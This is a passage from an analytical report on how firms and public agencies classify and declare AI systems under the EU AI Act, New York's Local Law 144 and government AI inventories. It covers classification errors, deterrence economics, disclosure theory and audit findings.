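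Of the 58 mismatches, 57 put the startup in too high a class. The models rated 49 low-risk startups as high-risk and missed no high-risk ones. Without the human review, the study would have reported 35% high-risk startups instead of 25%. However, the models may have missed some high-risk startups without the study detecting it. The reviewers saw the models' label before giving their own, and a label became final if both reviewers accepted it. If the models wrongly rated a startup as low-risk and both reviewers agreed, the error would count as a correct answer.

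In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by fixing the answers in advance. They had a language model write 339 scenarios, each for a chosen risk class, and then tested a system that retrieves passages of the Act and passes them to a fairly small model. They report an F1 score for each class, which combines the share of the class's scenarios that the system found with the share of its assignments to that class that were correct. The scores were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. The system recognised only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. Since there is no lower class, it must have placed the other 70 or so too high.

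Some of that is due to the test. The query had the model weigh privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which would make almost anything look risky and isn't how the Act defines its classes. The benchmark also bases its limited-risk class partly on Article 10, which in the Act is a duty for high-risk systems.

A bigger problem is that the scenarios don't read like descriptions of real products. One describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy high-margin goods without their awareness. The model that wrote the scenarios had instructions to make each prohibited one clearly violate the Act, so the wording largely gives away the right answer. A real vendor would call the same product "in-store audio optimisation". High scores on such cases are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on an actual brochure, and Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that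 legal experts still need to validate the data.

Newer models answer questions about the Act well. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, asked eight systems 110 expert-written questions, and GPT-5.5 with a simple search over the Act's text met every marking criterion on 89% of them. The two questions the systems failed most often were both about the exemption. One was whether a system that detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, is high-risk when it serves a listed use. The marking scheme required a clear "no", but most systems answered "not necessarily" and lost the mark.

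"Not necessarily" is the better answer, because profiling rules out the exemption, as in the European Commission's example of the tool that also evaluates recruiters. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference, and here the models' answers probably follow the law more closely than the experts' marking does.

Even a model that interprets the law perfectly needs facts about a system to classify it. The tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, looks for 44 facts that affect a system's classification. It found six of them in the CV ranker's documentation and five in the scan program's. Better models won't help much, because the provider either hasn't written the missing facts down or has them in unpublished files.

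### Which way honest errors go

An overseer would benefit from knowing whether honest mistakes tend to put systems in too low a risk class. If they don't, something else would have to explain a register full of under-classified systems.

The data so far don't show that people tend to underestimate risk. In the decision-tree experiment, participants rated some systems too low and others too high compared with the answer key. Some gave a high-risk rating to a device that plays sounds to keep tired truck drivers on the road, which was prohibited in the key. Others classified software that predicts reoffending as prohibited, though it was high-risk in the key. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call everything prohibited. Schnitzer and colleagues also saw people overestimate risk when employees checking the list of banned practices considered how their system might be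 misused rather than its intended purpose.

Models also mostly overstate risk, but one model did the opposite when it had too little information. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), the model and human experts agreed on the risk class of 90% of 138 AI uses. They disagreed on 14 uses, which the model labelled low-risk and the experts thought they had too little information to classify. A chatbot might likewise label a company's product low-risk if the company describes it vaguely.

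Honest confusion should make a market look riskier than it is if high-risk systems are a minority and providers misclassify both classes at the same rate. For example, if 150 of 1,000 systems are truly high-risk, the top of the Commission's range, and providers misclassify a third of each class, they would miss 50 high-risk systems but wrongly label 283 others high-risk. In total, 383 systems would carry the label. If the share of systems declared high-risk turns out well below the share that random audits find, confusion alone is unlikely to be the reason.

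Participants in these studies had nothing to lose by answering "high-risk". appliedAI assumed in 2023 that companies in doubt would choose the higher class to be safe, but it didn't test this. A company could equally ask its lawyers to recheck a high-risk classification because compliance would be expensive, and accept a lower one without review. The remaining errors would then tend to understate risk, even if each judgement was sincere. Testing this would require an experiment in which participants pay for a high-risk answer, and none of these studies included one.

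### What guidance can fix

Some of the mistakes seem easy to correct. A sentence of explanation and an example should be enough for people who confuse misuse with intended purpose, or who apply machinery law's definition to the AI Act. Providers can mostly look up whether a product law requires an outside check. In 2023, appliedAI found it unclear whether a bank that screens for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. The Commission has since answered no to a nearly identical question about an accounting firm in its draft guidelines. The decision-tree experiment, Schnitzer's tests and both German studies were finished before those guidelines appeared in May 2026, so they probably overstate how confused a careful provider would be today.

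Other disagreements come from the law itself. Gasiola and colleagues say the Act's classes are based on an abstract risk assessment that legislators and the Commission made in advance for whole categories of use. A provider then has to fit a particular product into one of these categories, and two competent lawyers can choose different ones. In the decision-tree experiment, agreement on the difficult cases fell from 0.23 to 0.09 when people were given more structure. A guide through the rules should have increased agreement if people had simply not known them.

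That evidence is thin because it comes from only four cases and one decision tree. The tree's first question was whether the system might significantly harm fundamental rights or EU values, which was one of the points people disagreed on most. The Commission's draft now leaves out that question for listed uses, which probably makes classifications more consistent.

An authority can reasonably expect providers to classify a system correctly when clear guidance resolves the ambiguity. When experts given the same file would choose different classes, a provider's disagreement with the authority is weak evidence of carelessness and even weaker evidence of bad faith. In those cases, a binding ruling would do more good than a fine, and it would also guide providers of similar products.

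## What a company gains and risks by declaring less

People in the classification experiments lost nothing by answering "high-risk", but a vendor that gives the same answer takes on expensive duties. Economists have a standard way to work out when someone facing such a choice will break the rule. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Under this assumption, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

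Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer hides some income if *t* > *pθ*, where *t* is the tax rate, *p* the probability of discovery and *θ* the penalty rate on hidden income. Sandmo calculates in *An Evasive Topic* that if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding income pays whenever the probability of discovery is below one half.

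A vendor can't under-declare its CV tool by 10%, so the calculation for a risk class is simpler. Let *C* be the cost of meeting the high-risk duties, *q* the detection probability, *F* the fine, and *L* whatever else the company loses if the authority catches it, such as customers. For a company that cares only about average outcomes, under-classification pays if

*q*(*F* + *L*) < *C*

The company does better to classify correctly once *q* is above *C*/(*F* + *L*).

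### The sum with AI Act figures

Article 99 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, caps the fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. For *C*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes an estimate from research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment that a 50-person firm with one product would face a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000.

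At the low end of that range, a company with €2 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €60 million to save €216,000, so any detection probability above 0.36% should deter it. A firm with €5 million in turnover risks at most €150,000, which is less than it saves, so by this formula the fine alone would not deter it even if discovery were certain. If discovery also cost the firm €500,000 in lost business, a tenth of its annual turnover, the detection probability needed to deter it would be about 33%.

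"Never" is slightly too strong, because the authority would also order the firm to comply, and the firm would then have to pay *C* unless it withdrew the product. With that cost included, the threshold detection rate becomes *C*/(*C* + *F* + *L*), which is 59% for the fine alone and 25% with the other losses. Both rates are still high compared with realistic audit frequencies for income tax, which Sandmo puts well below 10%.

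The 2026 amendment also extended the lower cap to small mid-caps (companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in turnover), according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. The maximum fine for a company at the top of that range fell from €15 million to €4.5 million, which raises its threshold from 1.4% to 4.8%.

### How much compliance costs

These thresholds depend heavily on *C*, which people have disputed since the Commission proposed the Act. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimated the annual cost of meeting the technical requirements at €29,277 for an average AI product, or €18,629 after deducting the cost of work that companies already do. Most of the larger estimates come from the quality management system, a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring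 its products. The study estimated that this system would cost €193,000 to €330,050 for a company without one, and €117,750 to €174,800 for a company that only had to upgrade.

| Compliance cost (*C*) | €2 billion turnover, fine only | €5 million turnover, fine only | €5 million turnover, fine plus €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €216,000 (50-person firm, first year) | 0.36% | never | 33% |
| €117,750 (upgrade of a quality system) | 0.20% | 79% | 18% |
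| €29,277 (technical requirements only) | 0.05% | 20% | 4.5% |
| €18,629 (the same, less usual practice) | 0.03% | 12% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the detection probabilities above which under-classification stops paying under the simple formula.

Commission staff defended leaving quality systems out of the official cost figures by saying that most AI companies already have them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the official assessment and the study behind it are therefore separate sources. CEPS, the think tank that carried out the study with two partners, replied to critics in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It accepts that the costs are significant for small firms but points out that only a company with no quality system bears them in full.

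The quality-system figures probably overstate the cost for a hiring tool. They include audits and a document review by an outside body, but the final Act lets vendors of hiring tools assess themselves. Removing those items lowers the low estimate from €193,000 to €124,900. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed extending simplified quality-system rules to small and medium-sized companies, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains.

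Other evidence suggests the estimates are too low. The study priced in-house labour at €32 an hour, but most of the experts at its workshop thought this rate unrepresentative of AI salaries. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000.

For a large company, paperwork may be a small part of *C*. If compliance work delayed a product by three months and cost €5 million in sales, the €2 billion company's threshold would rise from 0.36% to 8.7%. The €5 million is an invented figure, but avoiding a launch delay seems more likely to tempt a company of that size than saving €216,000.

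### Likely fines and late ones

The calculation uses the maximum fine, and a real fine would probably be smaller. Article 99 requires authorities to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally, and whether the company itself reported the breach. They may also consider the money the company saved. But they can't exceed the cap, so the fine on the €5 million firm can't recover the full €216,000. No authority has fined a provider for misclassifying a high-risk system, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

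If the €2 billion company could expect a fine of 5% of the maximum, or €3 million, its threshold would rise from 0.36% to 7.2%. Article 80 weakens deterrence further, because a provider that corrects its classification on time is fined only if the authority proves intent. If *m* is the probability that the authority can prove it, the expected loss for a provider that always corrects on time is *q*(*mF* + *L*). If *m* is one in ten, the company's threshold rises to 72%. When intent is hard to prove, a very large maximum fine can therefore deter a large company about as weakly as a small fine deters a small one.

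A company that gives the authority false or misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same lower cap for smaller companies. The fine doesn't cover information given without a request. Asking for the written assessment therefore lets an official check it and also exposes the provider to this fine if it sends a false one.

Raising fines is cheaper than hiring inspectors. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to make detection very rare and punishment correspondingly severe. But he notes that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict, which could offset the effect of harsher punishment. An AI authority might similarly hesitate to impose €60 million over a disputed reading of "narrow procedural task", so a higher maximum could reduce the chance that it fines anyone.

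Delay mostly favours the company. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 and don't apply to unchanged tools already on sale by then, so a vendor has a reason to release early and to call later updates minor. After that date, each year without detection saves more money. Maintaining a new quality system costs another €71,400 a year, according to the European Commission study. Over five years, the low estimate comes to €550,000, and the small firm's threshold rises to 85%, even with €500,000 of other losses. The authority also has more chances to find the tool over that time, but a 5% chance each year adds up to about 23% over five years, well short of 85%.

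Under-classification can also make detection less likely. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. If the vendor has exempted the tool, a rejected applicant has no such right and is less likely to learn enough to complain.

None of this predicts how many companies will under-classify. Dhami et al. (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes*, point out that the standard model predicts every taxpayer will hide some income, whereas about 30% do. Sandmo suggests several explanations. People may overestimate the chance of being caught, employers report most wages directly to the tax office, and some people would feel bad about cheating. He adds a "conscience tax" to the model, so that an honest person considers evasion only if it pays by some margin. A compliance officer may well need a similar margin before under-classifying,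 but field evidence on deterrence comes mainly from tax and pollution, with little from AI.

### Lawful ways to a lower class

A company can often reduce its duties without breaking a rule. Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which isn't. Sandmo notes that people who use a loophole must report their affairs openly to claim it, while evaders must hide theirs. A vendor that claims the Article 6(3) exemption is like the person using a loophole, because it must register. A vendor that describes its product so that it has no listed use gets the benefit without registering.

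Stating a narrow purpose is therefore the cheapest strategy. Its main cost is lost sales, since a vendor that consistently rules out ranking applicants can't advertise ranking. The vendor will be tempted to keep the legal documents narrow and let the sales staff hint at more. Some companies in the German startup study described their products too vaguely to classify. This doesn't show that they were avoiding regulation, since startups also write vague websites for ordinary reasons.

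A company can also choose how to measure risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a provider estimates the probability of harm only from observed cases, it has a reason to collect less data, because with no observations its estimate is zero. By a common statistical rule, finding no harmful errors in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A provider can also make a risk look smaller by measuring it per application rather than per year. An error that affects one applicant in 10,000 looks negligible per application, but a tool that handles 100,000 applications a year will almost certainly make it. The Commission's draft guidelines give providers less freedom to choose the measure when classifying listed uses, but providers would still have that freedom in the risk management that follows classification.

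Adding a nominal human reviewer also takes little time. A recruiter can glance at 1,000 applications for ten seconds each in under three hours. In the EU this shouldn't change the risk class of a tool with a listed use, but New York's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer there could reasonably decide that a recruiter's review takes its tool outside the law. The number of employers that have done so is unknown.

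Courts can disregard such arrangements. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the lending decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. That reasoning makes it risky for a company to rely on a nominal reviewer, though someone still has to find out how much the reviewer actually does.

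A single vendor gains little by splitting a product into modules. The split might work better if one company sold the formatter and an unrelated company sold the scorer, since each could truthfully describe its own part. This is an inference from the rules, and no one has documented the practice. Splitting a company to get the lower fine cap should normally fail, because the EU generally counts linked companies together when deciding whether a business is small.

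Numerical thresholds give companies a reason to stay just below them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer could stop training just short of that number or choose a way of counting operations that gives a lower total. But the direct cost of compliance is a weak reason to do so. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated, for an earlier draft of the rules, that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build such a model. A developer would more likely do it to avoid scrutiny or delay.

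### Pressure to declare more

Liability, however, makes it risky to declare less, because an injured person may sue even if no authority ever looks at the product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. A lift maker that wrongly decided its door-control model wasn't a safety component could therefore lose much of its defence.

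The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not discrimination, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant, though other laws may. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed an applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. A vendor that had tested its tool and kept records would have more evidence to offer in such a case, although the applicant's lawyers could also use those records against it.

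Customers also have a reason to care about a tool's risk class, because a wrong exemption can put them in breach too. A large employer could demand a warranty that the vendor classified the tool correctly. A warranty with €500,000 in compensation would account for all the "other losses" in the worked example. Small customers probably can't negotiate this, and some would prefer the exempt version because it means less work for them too.

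Professional duty affects the people who write the assessment. American conduct rules, for instance, forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know to be fraudulent, and a company can't restore a lawyer's lost licence by paying its own fine. That should discourage outright lies, but it does less to discourage debatable interpretations.

Investors also create pressure to declare AI that doesn't exist. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the agency and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. He had said the app used AI to complete purchases, but the authorities alleged that it relied on contract workers in the Philippines and that its automation rate was effectively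 zero.

A company can therefore exaggerate its AI to investors and play it down to regulators. An overseer can use the contradiction, especially since the AI Act counts sales material as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A vendor that advertises "AI that finds your best candidate" will struggle to describe the same product as a formatter in its assessment. Exaggeration may even push a harmless product into the high-risk class. A private presentation to investors is less useful, because an official may never see it and it may not count as sales material.

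Investors don't yet seem to penalise startups for being high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between the risk classes in its German sample. But the institute assigned those classes itself, so investors may not have known them. It also cautions that the finding is purely descriptive.

### Why silence isn't proof of guilt

An overseer might hope that these pressures make honest companies speak up and leave only the guilty silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when that would happen. Suppose CV tools have reliability scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each vendor chooses whether to publish its score. If buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, every vendor above 50 gains by publishing. The average among the silent vendors then falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only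 the worst vendor has nothing to gain.

This requires that every vendor has a score, that publishing is free, and that nobody can publish a false score. Ronald Dye dropped the first requirement in 1985. If only half the vendors have tested their tools, and buyers can't tell which, tested vendors that score below about 41 stay silent and are mistaken for untested ones. Only 29% of the silent vendors are hiding a poor score, and the rest have none to publish. Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also keeps some vendors quiet. If publishing costs the equivalent of ten points, every vendor that scores below 20 stays silent, including some well above the worst.

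AI declarations meet none of the three requirements. A company may not know that its staff use AI. Declaring a high-risk system can cost €216,000, and a company that admits using AI can lose its customers' trust. Few outsiders can check whether a published classification is correct. An overseer that treated every silent company as guilty would therefore accuse many that had nothing to declare or had never checked.

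But accepting "we never checked" as an excuse gives companies a reason not to check, much like the incentive to collect less data that Gasiola and colleagues describe. In the example, a rule that every vendor must test its tool would remove that excuse. Under that rule, if publishing were free and buyers could verify the scores, buyers could treat an unpublished score as evidence of a poor result.

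## What employers and public agencies have declared

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to decide whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring software, and very few have declared that it does. Student investigators, state auditors and people who sell the bias audits the law requires have described how this works in practice. Governments also declare their own AI use in inventories and public registers, and in a few cases an auditor has counted what agencies left out.

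### A test that depends on the employer

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation. That alone would include almost every product that ranks CVs. An employer must notify applicants and, every year, post a new bias audit by an independent auditor. The law places no duties on the vendor.

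The bias audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the women's "impact ratio" 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant's lawyer may see the ratio and use it against the employer.

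The law applies only if the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, had to define that phrase. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the phrase means relying on the score alone, giving it the most weight or letting it overrule another conclusion.

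If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and experience 30%, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the tool seems to fall outside the law even though it would rank applicants in much the same way. The employer might also avoid the law without changing the weights, by describing the interview and experience as a single criterion called "human assessment", worth 60%. DCWP might reject that description if it learned of it.

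As *Null Compliance* points out, two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. An official can't determine those duties by testing the software, because they depend on how much weight recruiters give its scores. Many recruiters probably couldn't say whether a score counted for 35% or 40% of their decision.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners, concludes that industry lobbyists got this definition narrowed until most companies considered their tools exempt. It also notes that the law doesn't cover a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. The claim about "most companies" is an impression rather than a count, and people who sell audits have an interest in a broader law. But they also talk to companies deciding whether they need an audit, which few outsiders do.

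### What the students could and couldn't find

In *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators from Cornell University searched for audits as a determined job applicant might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

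Of the 391 employers, 124 had no New York job open at the time. Leaving them out barely changes the result, since the other 267 had posted 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. Some employers that accepted that the law applied to them may therefore have done only half of what it requires. Or they may have sent the notice by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications.

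*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer has no such tool.
- It has one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is keeping it private.
- It notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

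Only some of these are breaches, so the researchers chose not to call the missing audits violations. They used the term "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer is complying.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the students' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

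The 23 denials don't show whether an employer has no tool or has one it considers exempt. An employer knowingly breaking the law would also be unlikely to answer the email.

Some employers have stretched or misunderstood the scope test on their websites. One posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt a tool, since a score that outweighs every other criterion is covered even if a human also has a say.

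Some evidence also suggests that some employers refused to publish their audits. Several audit firms told interviewers that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups before the students started looking, although it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level.

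Both facts would make sense if employers published good results and hid bad ones. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might well advise a client with a bad ratio not to publish it. But the researchers couldn't prove this happened, and some employers may have fixed or dropped a tool after a bad audit, as the law's supporters had hoped.

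The low numbers don't seem to have been due to a slow start, even though the students worked only a few months after the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching periodically for over a year, and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms.

They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The comparison is suggestive at best because, although such software often includes AI, some of it only stores applications, and a company may use AI features without giving them enough weight to meet the city's test.

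DCWP keeps no public collection of the audits, so even the declared tools are hard to track over time. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. A public register with permanent entries would fix this cheaply, but it would still omit employers that never posted anything.

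Some employers may have nothing to post because the law deterred them from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same bias audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

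Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the audits' data and methods, and how the companies had posted the audits. One company can account for several potential violations, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. No court or agency has confirmed the violations.

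DCWP's review process partly explains the gap. The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the agency's review criteria seem not to have covered everything the law requires.

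How the companies were chosen matters more than the disagreement about them, because every company in the review had already declared its tool. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published bias audits. Both teams checked whether declarations were correct, and neither measured how many employers should have posted an audit but didn't. The Comptroller's auditors also looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that might name users or vendors of hiring tools.

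DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The system didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

DCWP received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why. It told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance with this law, even when the phone line for complaints works. If an employer breaks the law by sending no notice, its applicants don't know that software scored them, so they are unlikely to complain.

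DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, stricter reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP declined to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It therefore agreed to check declared tools more carefully without committing to look for undeclared ones.

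DCWP's defence was a lack of resources, which is reasonable for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. A lack of legal power would be a better excuse, but DCWP seems more likely than not to have the power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it does, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that its commissioner can issue subpoenas, although *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no such power.

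Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and the agency now has a Research and Analytics Division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing city laws. WilmerHale now advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

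New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. The study could be useful, but the law doesn't require it to count how many employers use the tools, and that figure is still missing.

Cunningham and Witt report that from October 2027, Connecticut employers must disclose a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. An employer there couldn't avoid disclosure by giving the interview the same weight as the tool's score, but it would still decide for itself whether the score was a substantial factor. Connecticut also requires no bias audit.

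### Governments that list their own AI

Public agencies have less reason than vendors to hide their AI, since they have no product to sell and rarely risk a fine. Officials may still leave a tool undeclared because it embarrasses them, because they want to avoid the paperwork, or because they don't know their agency has it.

New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. In 2023 the Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in a sample of agencies that included the police and education departments. A follow-up audit found that by April 2026 the city had only partially carried out the recommendations (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The city still had no complete inventory, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

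The city's technology office answered that its latest annual report, published in March, listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Without a second source, the city can't tell whether agencies had become more honest, had bought more software, or both.

The law required the city to create a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. According to City & State, city hall said over the summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget had six positions for it. Six people could check a sample of agencies quite thoroughly if they were allowed to choose the sample. The state government isn't obviously doing better. A separate audit of four state agencies, reported by Government Technology, found central guidance and oversight of their AI "inadequate".

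Federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since a December 2020 executive order. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The inventory also includes a risk label chosen by the agency.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, assess their impact and continue to monitor them. The memo presumes that certain uses, such as screening job applicants, are high-impact. But an agency's own officials can decide, with its chief AI officer, that a particular use doesn't meet the definition if they document the decision. The chief AI officer can also waive some of the requirements.

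This is close to the Article 6(3) exemption, and "principal basis" allows the same argument as New York's scope test. An agency that wants to use a CV ranker could say the ranking was only one of several things its recruiters considered. The difference is that the chief AI officer works for the agency and is often also responsible for getting it to use more AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the early inventories in a December 2023 report. Of 23 agencies, 20 had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three had reported none. Only five of the 20 had given comprehensive information about every use they listed. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as missing project stages. Two of the 15 included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

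This is mostly evidence about the quality of the entries. The GAO had no list of the systems agencies actually used, so it couldn't calculate how many were missing.

An earlier GAO report shows how a missing entry can arise without anyone lying. In 2021 the GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers about facial recognition. Fourteen used systems owned by someone else, such as a state or a private company, and 13 of those did not track which ones their employees used. One agency told the GAO that its employees used no such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

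The agency's first answer was probably sincere and completely wrong. Asking the employees corrected it, and that must have cost almost nothing.

The inventories have grown quickly since then. The 2024 inventory listed 2,133 uses. Agencies marked 351 of them, about 16%, as affecting rights or safety, the categories that "high-impact" has since replaced. As with New York's city government, nobody can say how much of the growth comes from new AI rather than better reporting.

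Agencies published most of their 2025 inventories in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security declared Mobile Fortify, a controversial facial recognition app that immigration officers use to identify people in the street, and correctly classified it as high-impact. But the news site 404 Media had revealed the app seven months earlier, in June 2025, which shows that an accurate annual inventory can still come too late for the people it is supposed to inform.

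### Where somebody had a second list

The Netherlands comes closest to a count of the AI systems that public agencies leave undeclared. Its government has kept a public algorithm register since December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They reported 433, of which only about 5%, or roughly 22, were in the register.

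No law required the organisations to register most of these systems at the time, and many of the 433 were experiments, so the 95% figure is not a violation rate. It does show how little a largely voluntary register includes, even when its contributors have no profits to protect. The organisations had also not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, so they couldn't have declared a risk class for those.

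Britain made its register compulsory for government departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered an AI system since the rule took effect. By January 2025, the register contained 33 records, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

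Most of the newly registered tools were probably in use before Christmas, which suggests that departments were late to register them rather than that they thought the rule didn't apply. Embarrassment over the newspaper story may have prompted some entries, but departments must have been preparing others before it appeared. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 public bodies said they had deployed AI. The survey used a broader definition than the register, so subtracting one count from the other doesn't give the number of omissions from the register.

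| Who declares | Independent second list? | What is known about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers | No | Number unknown; 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply |
| New York City agencies | No | Inventory incomplete; number unknown |
| US federal agencies | No complete one | One agency missed over 1,000 face searches until it polled its staff |
| British departments | Partly, a survey with a broader definition | No new entries for about nine months, then a rush |
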